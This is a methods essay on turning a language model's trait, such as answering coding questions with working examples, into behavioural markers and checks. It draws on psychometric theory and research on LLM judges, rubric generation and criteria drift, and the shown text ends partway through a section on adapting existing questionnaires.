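# Turning an abstract model trait into behavioural markers that can be checked

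## Traits, markers and checks

People who build, compare or study language models often describe them in general terms, such as "cautious" or "answers coding questions with working examples rather than explanations". These descriptions influence which model a company buys and what a developer changes in the next version, but nobody can check one until someone says what it looks like in an actual answer. Psychologists met the same problem long ago with words such as "dominant" and "anxious", and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

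### From a trait to a check

A *trait* is a tendency in how a model behaves across many outputs, described in general terms. The coding description is an example. It concerns what a model usually does, so a single answer can neither establish nor refute it. For convenience, we can still say that a single answer "shows" or "has" the trait if it is the kind of answer the tendency consists of.

A *facet* is one distinct part of a trait, still too general to check directly. The coding trait has at least three facets: the code does what the user asked for, the user can run it without adding anything, and the answer is given mainly through the example, not the prose. Another person might divide the trait differently, and there is probably no single right way to do it.

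A *marker* is a concrete property that is either present or absent in a single output. Three examples are opening with runnable code, including the imports (the lines that load the libraries the code depends on), and keeping the explanation short.

A *check* is the procedure that decides whether a marker is present. A program, a model or a person can carry it out. For the short explanation, a program might remove the code and count the remaining words, with a limit of 60 (an invented figure). Because the check is separate from the marker, it can give the wrong result. This program would ignore a forty-line comment inside the code, even though such a comment would ordinarily be considered explanation.

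A *judge* is a language model that receives an output and a stated criterion and decides whether the output meets it. Judges are useful for criteria that a program cannot easily check, such as whether an example addresses the problem the user described. They also make mistakes, so a judge's verdict does not establish whether the output meets the criterion.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "How do I parse an ISO date in Python?" An ISO date uses the international year-first format, and parsing it turns the text into an object that a program can compute with. Both answers below are invented.

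**Answer A**

```python
from datetime import datetime

moment = datetime.fromisoformat("2026-10-07T14:30:00")
print(moment.year)
```

Before Python 3.11 this call rejects a trailing Z.

**Answer B**

ISO 8601 is an international standard for writing dates and times, with the year first, then the month, then the day. In Python's standard library, the `datetime.datetime.fromisoformat` method takes a string in this format and returns an object with the year, month and day as attributes. Support for less common variants of the standard depends on the Python version and is described in that version's documentation.

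Answer A has the trait. It opens with code that runs and prints 2026, its first line is the import, and the explanation is nine words long. Answer B fails on all three markers because it has no code, so no imports, and about ninety words of prose.

Everything in Answer B is true, though, and it names the right method. A student who wants to know what an ISO date is would learn more from it than from Answer A. Whether the trait makes an answer better depends on who is asking and why.

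### Why the name is not enough

Anyone who reads the trait's name could sort these two answers without markers. But if Answer A lacked its import line, an experienced programmer would still see a working example, because she would add the line without thinking. A beginner would paste the code, get an error message, and see an example that does not work. They would label the same answer differently, even though both accept the trait as described. Readers could also disagree if the complete Answer A were followed by Answer B, because giving an example "rather than" an explanation could require the explanation to be absent or only to come second.

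Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "aggressiveness" as an example of a trait that people define differently. One person uses the word for overt assault on others, while another also includes repressed hostile reactions. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) reports ratings in which panels of 29 to 79 people judged how good an example each of 100 acts was of a trait such as dominance. Average agreement between one rater and another ranged from .12 to .44 across six traits, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The panels' pooled ratings were much steadier, with reliabilities of .95 or more for every trait except agreeableness, at .77. For dominance, the two figures were .20 and .95. So a large group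 can have a stable shared idea of a trait even though any two of its members agree rather little. The raters scored typicality on a seven-point scale, which is harder than answering yes or no, so agreement about coding answers may well be higher. But a single person's *trait label*, meaning a verdict on whether an output shows the trait, given without seeing the markers, is an unreliable basis for a result.

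### Markers that are part of the trait, and markers that are only evidence of it

Markers make the disagreement visible, because the programmer and the beginner can now argue about the import line instead of the word "working". Some markers are part of the trait, while others only tend to accompany it. "The code works", in the sense that it does what the user asked, is part of the trait. If Answer A misspelled `fromisoformat`, it would lack the trait however short it was. "The prose is short" tends to accompany the trait, because a model that answers mainly through the example has less left to explain. If Answer A had three more paragraphs on the history of ISO 8601 below the code, it would be wordier than necessary, but the user would still have a working example.

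Read strictly, the phrase "rather than explanations" in the trait's name makes short prose part of the trait. A looser reading, which leaves brevity out, seems closer to what people want from such a model. It also explains why the eight-word reply "Use the fromisoformat method of the datetime class" would strike most people as lacking the trait, even though it is short.

Social scientists similarly distinguish two kinds of indicator. A *reflective* indicator is an effect of the thing being measured, and a *formative* indicator helps to make up that thing. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives exposure to stress as a case where the usual assumption that indicators are reflective looks wrong, because changing jobs, getting divorced and moving home are sources of stress rather than symptoms of it. The standard example is socio-economic status, which *A critical review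 of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* breaks down into occupation, education, residence and income. A change in income changes a person's status, but a change in status need not alter all four. So formative indicators need not rise and fall together, whereas reflective indicators of the same thing generally should.

Removing a reflective indicator may reduce reliability somewhat but leave what is being measured largely unchanged, while removing a constitutive one can redefine the construct, the attribute that the measurement is meant to capture (Kruasom, 2026, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*). Bollen and Lennox, quoted in Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), made the second point earlier and more bluntly: "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

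For the coding trait, this means that dropping "the prose is short" removes a clue. Verdicts on borderline answers become somewhat less certain, but they still concern the same trait. Dropping "the code works" changes which trait is being judged. For example, an answer to the date question could consist of an import line and a command to print today's date. It would pass all three starting markers, because it opens with runnable code, includes its import and explains nothing at length, but it would not parse anything. Without a marker for working code, the set only describes answers that look like coding examples.

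The starting markers include both parts of the trait and mere evidence of it. Imports are part of the trait wherever the code needs them, because the code fails without them. "Opens with runnable code" combines two properties. The code's ability to run is part of the trait, but its position at the top is only evidence, since an answer with one sentence of greeting before the code would be just as much an example of the trait. It may be better to split a marker like that before deciding whether to keep it.

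Correlations cannot show which markers belong to a trait. If a model's working answers are nearly always its short ones, for example, the two markers rise and fall together whichever of them belongs to the trait. Kruasom makes the general point that high correlation can come from shared wording or a shared method, so whether one indicator can stand in for another is a conceptual question.

The borrowed terms fit loosely. Working code is part of the trait's definition, not a cause of the trait in the way that divorce is a cause of stress. Researchers who study formative measurement also disagree about it, and according to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject the idea that formative models give a construct its empirical meaning. That dispute concerns statistical models of unobserved variables. Deciding which markers can safely be dropped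 requires only the weaker claim that some markers are part of the definition and others are not.

### Operational definitions and what replaced them

Defining a trait as whatever the checks measure is a quick way to end all arguments about what it means. Bridgman (1927) proposed this kind of definition for the concepts of physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, where he called a concept "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". On his account, length is what one gets by laying a measuring rod along an object repeatedly and counting. Strictly speaking, a different procedure for finding length defines a different concept, which ought to have a different name.

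Bridgman had practical reasons to think this way. His laboratory at Harvard reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing pressure gauge broke down in the process, so he had to work out what "pressure" could mean where no instrument could measure it. He also admired Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, which replaced a notion everybody took for granted with a procedure for deciding whether two distant events happen at the same time. He did allow scientists to keep one name for several procedures, as long as the results agreed wherever more than one applied.

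Under an operational definition, having the coding trait would mean only passing the checks. This would settle the dispute between the programmer and the beginner at once, but it has serious drawbacks. Raising the word limit from 60 to 80 would create a new trait, and nobody could object that the answer which prints today's date passes every check but lacks the trait.

Psychologists adopted operational definitions enthusiastically, but then faced the objection that no single measurement fully captures a concept. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of hunger, which an experimenter can define as the time since an animal was last fed. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept this definition as equivalent to hunger, because elapsed time does not account for other factors, such as how much energy the animal has spent.

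In their own proposal, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws or lawlike statements, some connecting it to things people can observe and some connecting it to other constructs. Observations bear on the construct through this network, but the construct does not reduce to any of them. The network must still connect to observation somewhere, the steps of inference must be public, and a person whose predictions keep failing cannot go on claiming that the test measures what they said it did.

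Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how a concept can outgrow its original measure. At first, people knew only that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in step with the feeling, that observers agree more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that other regularities, such as melting points, are more consistent when measured with a thermometer. Eventually a theory of molecular motion explained why. Touch, once the only criterion, is now a minor and unreliable one. Behavioural markers could in principle develop in the same way. They are first judged by how well they match people's trait labels, but a good enough set might one day justify correcting a label, provided that several kinds of evidence, and not the markers alone, supported the correction.

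Researchers have since applied the distinction to language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report a score on a set of mathematics problems as though it were mathematical ability, when users care whether the system can do mathematics.

Buss and Craik kept more of Bridgman's concreteness. In their act frequency approach, a trait is a summary of acts. "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period she performed many arrogant acts, relative to a norm for acts of that kind. The description can hold even if she sometimes acts otherwise. To find out which acts count as dominant, for example, they asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. Buss and Craik then cut the lists to 100 acts per trait and gave them to the rating panels. The panels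 rated "I forbade her to leave the room" among the most typical dominant acts and "I walked ahead of everybody else" among the least typical.

A language model's trait can be understood in much the same way, with outputs in place of acts. The trait is then a matter of relative frequency, so a single lapse proves little. If a model opens 70 per cent of its answers with code (an invented figure), that rate is high only if other models do so less often and the count excludes requests to which the trait does not apply. Buss and Craik also insisted that such a trait explains nothing. Saying that a model opened with code because it has the coding trait only describes its habit again. The cause must lie elsewhere, such as in its training or instructions.

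Describing a trait as one behaviour "rather than" another can wrongly imply that more of the first means less of the second. Buss and Craik asked 100 students which of the acts they had performed, and those who reported many acts of one kind, such as dominant ones, did not reliably report fewer of the opposite kind, such as submissive ones. Buss and Craik cautioned that this could be an artefact, since some people say yes to everything on a questionnaire. Still, a model that gives many working examples may also give many long explanations, so it seems wiser to count the two separately.

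The approach has a weakness that also applies to markers. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the study in German with the same six traits and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. Similarly, short prose is equally typical of a model that answers with examples and of one that is curt about everything.

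## Stating what the trait is for and when it applies

It helps to write half a page about the trait before listing markers. A description such as "answers coding questions with working examples rather than explanations" doesn't specify which questions count, what the example should do for the user, or how such a model differs from one that is simply curt. Anyone who starts with the checks has to decide these things one check at a time, and may well decide them differently each time.

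Adding a definition to a trait's name also changes verdicts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the same texts against the same criteria twice, once with only each criterion's name and once with its name and definition. The verdict flipped in 46 per cent of cases. Some of those flips may have occurred because a model can answer the same question differently each time, but a rate that high suggests that a name and its definition often refer to different things.

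### What goes into the statement

The statement covers the trait's purpose, its triggers, its exceptions, its opposite, and the traits that people easily confuse with it.

The *purpose* is what the trait does for the user. The coding trait gives the user an answer they can run and adapt. Knowing the purpose helps in judging cases that nobody thought to list. A dense line of code that gives the right result is a runnable example, but it serves only half of the purpose if the user cannot follow it well enough to change it. Comments inside the code are a kind of explanation, but they make the code easier to adapt, so there is little reason to count them against the answer.

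A *trigger* is a kind of request in which the trait should appear, and an *exception* is a kind in which leaving it out is not a fault. Together they determine which answers are counted. Suppose the trait is giving a working code example, and a model receives 100 coding requests, of which 60 are triggers and 40 are "why" questions, which are exceptions (all figures invented). If the model gives an example for 54 of the triggers and only explanations for the other requests, its rate is 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent. Dividing by all 100 requests would lower that rate to 54 per cent and would reward a model that wrongly adds code to the "why" questions too, because a model that added code to every answer would score 100 per cent.

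The *opposite* is what a model without the trait does when a trigger occurs. For the coding trait, the opposite is describing the method and leaving the user to write the code. This definition uses the looser reading of "rather than", which allows prose alongside the example but not in place of it.

Naming the traits that people confuse with this one helps keep labellers from treating them as the same. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators who scored language models' answers over three rounds took an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Someone labelling coding answers could easily treat brevity as a sign of the trait, since short answers and working examples often occur together. The simplest protection is to include a short answer with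 no working example, such as the earlier eight-word reply that only named the `fromisoformat` method.

Code correctness is part of the trait, so it is harder to separate from it, but correct code is not always a working example. A single line can correctly call a method on a variable but produce an error when the user runs it by itself, because the user has not created the variable yet.

For the coding trait, a first version of the statement might read as follows.

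One example of a trait is answering coding questions with working examples rather than explanations. Its purpose is to give the user an answer they can run and adapt. It applies to "how do I" questions about code, such as "How do I parse an ISO date in Python?" It does not apply to "why" questions, such as "Why does Python have both lists and tuples?", to requests for an explanation, or to requests too incomplete to code, such as "How do I connect to the database?" from a user who has not named the database. Answers to these count neither for nor against the trait. The opposite behaviour is describing the method in prose and leaving the user to write the code. The trait is easily confused with brevity and with code correctness, but a short reply may contain no example, and a correct line of code may not run by itself.

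### The first labelling round

This version will have gaps, and looking at concrete examples is probably a better way to find them than thinking harder. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into writing and design which holds that people often work out what they want only by looking at possible results. In one example, a user wants an essay in a "unique tone" but recognises that tone only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant. Kim and colleagues built this assumption into the simulated users with which they trained their models, so their results with those users cannot confirm it. But it fits the ordinary experience that people answer "What do you mean by a working example?" more vaguely than "Is this a working example?"

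Two people each label about 20 answers as clear, absent or borderline. They work separately, using only the statement, and explain each label in a sentence. If they think a request is not a trigger, they set the answer aside. The answers should come from more than one model and include a few exceptions, a few short answers without code and a few long ones with it. It also helps if the two people differ as users do, like the programmer and the beginner who disagreed about the import line.

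Suppose they agree on 16 of the 20 and disagree on the four below. The answers, labels and amendments are all invented.

| Answer | Programmer | Beginner | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code without its import line | clear | absent | Purpose: a beginner can run the answer without writing more code |
| Complete code with a placeholder for the user's password | clear | borderline | Purpose: the user may have to fill in values that only they know |
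| Three paragraphs of explanation, then a complete example | borderline | clear | Opposite: explanation counts against the trait only if the user cannot use the example without it |
| Prose in reply to "How do I choose between a list and a tuple?" | absent | set aside | Triggers: the user wants code, however they phrase the request |

The main advantage of dividing the statement into parts is that each amendment changes a particular part. Some disagreements need no amendment because one person misread the answer, which is usually clear from the written reasons. If the programmer and the beginner still cannot agree about the missing import, they may be describing two traits for two groups of users. In that case, two statements are better than a compromise that suits neither group.

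The round is meant to repair the statement, and 20 answers are too few for much else. Agreement on 16 of 20 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent, which is too imprecise to report as a measure of how well people agree. Testing markers against trait labels takes a larger sample. After amending the statement, the two people should label all 20 answers again, including the ones they agreed on, because their standards have probably shifted.

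### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this movement *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their tool, EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it on a task that involved extracting entity names from tweets.

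The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. One said of a criterion about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

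The hashtag criterion also shows how a disagreement can stay hidden. Everyone wanted outputs without hashtags, but one participant meant that the tool should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another meant that it should extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the hashtag character. The check matched only one participant's grades, and more grading could not fix this because every candidate check for that criterion used the same interpretation.

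Labellers' standards can drift because they are learning or because they are becoming more lenient, and they may find it hard to tell which. For example, labellers might begin by requiring complete code, then relax the rule after seeing a dozen answers with a placeholder for a password. That seems right, since the user knows the password and can still run the answer. But they might also start accepting missing imports, only because the model leaves them out so often. They should keep a change if it makes the labels follow the trait's purpose more closely, but not if its only justification is that the model usually behaves that way. This matters most when comparing two models, because a standard adapted to one model's habits will be unfair to the other.

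Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because the changes depended on the particular outputs people saw. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep coming up that the existing rules do not cover. This is a reasonable guess, but a single study of nine people doing one task cannot show what happens after a month of labelling.

Later work has found the same pattern, though some of the researchers are the same. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for items such as essays and job applications. The participants found their criteria gradually, by working through the scored records, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. In response, the researchers built a tool that compares records in pairs, derives criteria from the comparisons, and lets the user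 edit them. This reverses the usual order, in which people write the criteria before they look at any scores.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tried to measure how judgement changes over time in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, and the researchers did not know that it would. Its two sets of ratings had a reliability of only .59, where 1 would mean identical scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the change was more than noise.

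Most of what Zhang and colleagues call drift may be plain inconsistency. The repeated idea's average rating rose by only 0.44 points, a change that could easily be chance, and the weight that people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change detectably. In EvalGen, by contrast, people changed the criteria themselves. Either problem can produce a false improvement. Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second occasion. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's rating had risen by more than that without any change to the idea.

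Their remedy of repeating an item takes little enough work to use in a labelling round. The two labellers can put four or five of the original answers into every later batch, without marking them as repeats. If their labels for those answers have changed, a difference between batches may come from the labellers rather than the models. They should also number each version of the statement and record which version they used for each label.

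### Which traits can be put into words

The labelling round assumes that two people who disagree can eventually find words for the difference. This may not hold for every trait. In their study from October 2026, Spangher and colleagues tried to find out which concepts one language model can convey to another in words. Their central test works like this:

1. A model called the transmitter receives a prompt that states a concept, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?", and labels a set of texts yes or no.
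2. Another model, the receiver, sees some of the texts (typically 30) with their labels, but not the prompt. It writes a prompt that it thinks would have produced those labels.
3. The transmitter applies the receiver's prompt to texts that the receiver has not seen.
4. The researchers compare the resulting labels with those that the original prompt produces on the same texts.

Comparing labels on new texts is less simple than comparing the two prompts, but it avoids rewarding a receiver that picks up the vocabulary of the labelled texts and writes a prompt that sounds right without having found the rule. The score is the *mutual information* between the two sets of labels, I(m; m′), which is the number of bits by which knowing one set reduces uncertainty about the other. It can never exceed H(m), the uncertainty in the original labels. H(m) is 1 bit if half of those labels are yes and half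 are no. If every label is no, H(m) is zero and there is nothing to recover.

Recovery was usually low. In one run with Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, prompts containing a concept's name and definition recovered an average of .043 bits over 449 concepts, out of about .42 bits in the labels. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised the average by only .007 bits.

Spangher and colleagues then sorted 1,270 concepts from eight domains, including humour, creative writing, peer review, mathematics and press releases, by what happened as models became more capable. They used 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that are now well behind the frontier. Their reference was the models' performance on simple rules that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

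For 321 concepts, performance levelled off without falling clearly short of this reference. Many were local features, such as the active voice or a joke's set-up and punchline. For 884, performance was still rising with the strongest models. These concepts were more often properties of a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. For the remaining 65, performance levelled off below the reference. Even GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, did not reach the reference on any of them. Spangher and colleagues describe the 65 as concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as having a distinct comic persona or writing a faithful parody. Only 23 per cent of the 65 fell into that category, though that is higher than the 6 per cent among the other concepts.

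People do not necessarily struggle with the same concepts. The researchers looked for published studies of human agreement on the 65 concepts and found one for 37 of them. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of those 37, or 76 per cent. For example, trained annotators agreed on whom a dark-humour meme targets at .72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining 28 concepts had no study, so the 76 per cent does not describe all 65. The highest agreement came almost entirely from trained coders using a fixed codebook. A codebook states the concept in writing, so a written description may be enough for readers with the training and background to use it.

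Even when models apply a trait consistently, people may not agree on what it means. Studies had measured human agreement on 679 of the concepts that models conveyed well or increasingly well, and people agreed poorly on 53 per cent of them. However, one study of short stories supplies more than a third of those poor results, and many of the studies measured something only loosely related to the concept.

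Spangher and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the reconstruction test. A high score shows that the transmitter followed some rule that can be put into words, but the rule may be the wrong one. Suppose the transmitter should label coding answers that contain a working example but instead labels those shorter than the median. The receiver could work this out and write "the answer is short", and the two sets of labels would match on new answers. Recovery would be high even though neither model had used the trait.

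The researchers checked how easily this happens by replacing the real labels for 60 concepts with labels from simple rules about length, digits or punctuation. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, recovery fell from .044 to .013 bits because the model kept writing rules about the subject and missed the simple pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because larger receivers were better at recovering a simple rule when the prompt stated one, so a stronger model might also recover an unintended one.

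Spangher and colleagues formed the three groups by measuring how closely each model's labels agreed with the consensus of the other models, not by using the reconstruction score. The groups need separate caution because models can agree on a mistake. The size of the smallest group also depends heavily on the measure of capability. With one alternative measure it shrank from 65 concepts to 12, and with another it grew to 273.

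All eight domains are creative or qualitative, and the researchers do not know whether procedural concepts behave the same way. Checking whether code runs and does what the user asked seems much more like checking a text for a question mark than recognising a comic persona, so this coding trait is probably among the easier ones to state. "Writes code the way our team would" is probably harder to state, and choosing labellers who have worked on the team may help more than adding sentences to the statement.

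## Finding candidate markers

The next step after stating the trait and labelling a set of answers is to list properties that might serve as markers. The list should be broad, because later tests can only remove bad candidates.

Most recent work on this problem concerns *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that a judge uses to score a model's answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by the basis for their criteria: the requirements of the task, outputs that models have already produced, or established principles and outside knowledge. Someone looking for markers can work in roughly the same ways, by dividing the trait into facets and the facets into markers, comparing outputs that have the trait with outputs that lack it, or adapting an existing instrument. Because a rubric usually describes a good answer and a marker describes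 an answer with the trait, the methods for developing rubrics transfer better than the criteria.

### Working down from the trait

This method starts with the statement and involves asking, for each facet, what would have to be true of an answer. The question is repeated until a reader could find each property present or absent. For example, "the code is complete" is still too general. It can be divided into whether the code includes its imports, whether it creates the variables it uses, and whether it leaves anything for the user to write, which are all specific enough to check.

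The obvious alternative is to write down a list straight away. In October 2026, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared the two approaches on 1,500 requests. Half were medical and half came from a mixed set that included coding, and experts had already written criteria for all of them. A model called GLM-4.7-Flash saw only the request and generated its own criteria in three ways:

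- **Flat:** One prompt asked for a list of separate criteria.
- **Tree:** One prompt asked for two to eight broad branches. Further prompts either left a branch alone or split it into two to six narrower criteria, and then did the same with those.
- **Matched flat:** The model ran the flat prompt as many times as the tree had needed calls for that request, and the researchers averaged the results. This was meant to rule out the possibility that the tree did better only because it used more calls.

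Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA and the older Llama 3.1 405B, compared the generated lists with the experts' criteria. *Coverage* is the share of the experts' criteria that a generated list fully covers. *Novelty* is the share of the generated criteria that are valid and relevant but missing from the experts' list.

| Measure and judge | Flat | Matched flat | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, DeepSeek | 52.17% | 56.78% | 57.39% |
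| Coverage, Llama | 42.11% | 41.13% | 43.90% |
| Novelty, DeepSeek | 9.69% | 9.16% | 11.46% |
| Novelty, Llama | 22.37% | 25.09% | 27.49% |

The tree scored highest on every row, but its lead over the matched flat lists was small. The lead in coverage was 0.61 points with one judge and 2.77 with the other, and the lead in novelty was 2.30 and 2.40. Scores differed much more between the judges. Coverage for the same tree lists was 57 per cent with DeepSeek as the judge and 44 per cent with Llama.

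The matched control also leaves out the most natural competitor, a pooled list. It averages several flat lists, which only gives the quality of a typical flat list. Someone who could make several calls would pool the lists and delete the duplicates, and the result might well match the tree. The two flat figures for coverage also differ by 4.6 points with the DeepSeek judge, which is odd because an average of many flat runs should be close to a single run, and this unexplained gap is several times the tree's lead.

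So the experiment gives only a weak reason to work through facets. A better reason is that grouping the markers by facet makes it easy to see when part of the trait has none.

The facets also help the judge later. Qian and colleagues edited answers to break particular criteria, then asked judges to identify exactly which ones were broken. Success rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points when the judge saw each criterion together with the broader headings above it. It fell by up to 7.5 points when the judge checked the headings first and skipped everything under a heading that looked fine. So it makes sense to record each marker's facet but still check every marker.

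The main weakness of working down is that it only finds criteria that someone thinks of. Even the tree lists missed between 43 and 56 per cent of the experts' criteria, depending on the judge. Working down can also produce criteria that sound reasonable but add nothing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, examined a dataset of model-written rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random and retrained the model that relied on the rubrics, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points.

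Rereading the list is an unreliable way to find the bad entries. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked other models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 72, 40 and 38 per cent of the time when it saw only the rubrics, and 84, 91 and 73 per cent of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version.

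Working down is most useful when the statement is clear and there are few model outputs. It is the only one of the three methods that needs neither outputs nor an existing instrument to start.

### Comparing outputs

If labelled answers are available, people can compare those that have the trait with those that lack it and write down the differences. This can reveal properties that nobody would have predicted from the trait's name.

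*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automated an early version of this. It compared answers from two models rather than answers with and without a trait, but the procedure would be much the same. GPT-4o read a few requests with both models' answers and proposed differences between them, such as one being more formal. The system kept the differences that came up most often. Two other models then judged each pair of answers on these differences, deciding, for example, which answer was more formal. The system discarded any difference if the judges barely agreed on it or if it hardly separated the two models being compared. Finally, it looked for new differences in the pairs where it still could not tell which model had written which answer.

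Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on questions that both people and GPT-3.5 had answered. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had made ten observations about how such answers differed. VibeCheck's top ten differences matched eight of these observations, but three of the differences restated the same one, that GPT-3.5 wrote longer and more detailed answers. VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, and that it kept strictly to the question while people strayed from it.

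Length and layout come up so readily partly because every answer has them, whatever the request. More important faults tend to be specific to one answer, such as a missing import or code that reads the wrong column of a file, so a procedure that keeps the most frequent differences will favour surface features. Surface features are also visible to anyone who reads the answer, whereas discovering that code fails may require running it.

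Filtering by agreement can make the problem worse, because judges easily agree on surface features. When VibeCheck compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the judges agreed more about the use of bold and italics than about any of the other nine leading differences.

Surface features may also accompany the trait, as short prose does here, so a comparison that reports them is not necessarily wrong.

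A comparison can also pick up the habits of a particular model. Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved. The five leading differences were all in presentation, such as headings and labelled steps, and they were enough to identify which model had written an answer 97 per cent of the time. If most of the answers with the coding trait come from one model, the differences found may likewise reflect that model instead of the trait, so both groups should include answers from the same models.

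Later methods try to make the comparison more rigorous. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model first lists the differences between two answers, with references to where they occur, and only then turns them into criteria. Liu and colleagues require each judgement to quote the relevant parts of both the request and the answer. This makes it harder for a model to propose a criterion that merely sounds right.

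*SibylSense* (2026) uses a prompt that covers many pairs of answers at once, which is closer to what is needed to find markers of a trait. The prompt tells a model to list differences that separate most of the good answers from most of the bad ones, without including facts from any particular request. For example, "includes every import" would qualify, but "uses `fromisoformat`" would be too specific.

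Any method that looks only at differences between two groups will miss what they have in common. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) therefore also treats content shared by the better and worse answers as probably essential. This seems a useful correction, although shared content can just as easily be a habit of all the models.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) offers two ways to deal with surface features. Its prompt asks for each proposed criterion to be labelled by type, with options including format, style and conciseness, so it is easy to see when these dominate the list. It also has a model write an answer that looks plausible to a casual reader but is substantively worse. For the coding trait, this could be a neat, short answer whose code reads the wrong part of the date. If such an answer meets a candidate marker, that marker cannot establish the trait by itself.

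Yang and colleagues also test whether a criterion is needed. They take an answer that meets the criterion and edit it as little as possible so that it no longer does. This comparison can mislead, because the edit may damage the answer in other ways. In their example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it gives no reason.

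They therefore add a second comparison, in which a model writes the best answer it can *without* meeting the criterion. In this example, the model might point out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Editing this answer to use two steps does not improve it, so the criterion is unnecessary. Someone looking for markers can use the same procedure but ask whether the answer has the trait instead of whether it is better.

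There is little evidence that comparing outputs gives better criteria overall. In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) tested two methods on 100 pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs with checklists written directly from the request, and in 70 with checklists derived by comparing answers. The difference could be chance, and each checklist was for a single request. A request often states what the answer needs, so comparing answers may help more for a trait with a vague name.

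The candidates that best separate the two groups also should not be chosen automatically. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues selected revised criteria by how well they distinguished six sample answers and how consistently two judges applied them. Nearly 18 per cent of the selected revisions failed a check of whether they made sense for the task. Applying that check first removed all the invalid ones, but almost half of the improvement in how well the criteria separated answers was lost. The trade-off is probably worthwhile, since a marker that separates answers for the wrong reason will fail as soon as the answers change.

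Comparing outputs works best for traits that people can recognise more easily than describe. It needs at least a few dozen labelled answers, including some that are unusual for their group, such as long answers with the trait and short ones without it.

### Adapting an existing instrument

For some traits, existing work can supply candidate markers. Psychologists have questionnaires for empathy and impulsiveness, and researchers have published lists of behaviours that make a model seem human and of common defects in generated code. It is hard to turn an item written for another purpose into something that can be found in a model's output.

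Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research took candidate markers from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). Removing duplicates and filler left 260 statements, which they reworded as tendencies in giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that someone upset should try this. They dropped statements with no equivalent in advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 155.

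The researchers next turned each statement into 16 scenarios. In each, a user faces a dilemma with two possible actions, one that supports the statement and one that opposes it. Three annotators checked each scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 of 2,480 that all three accepted. Ten other annotators then chose the action they preferred. These annotators came from a pool of 550 people, according to Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) in Google Research's April post of the same title.

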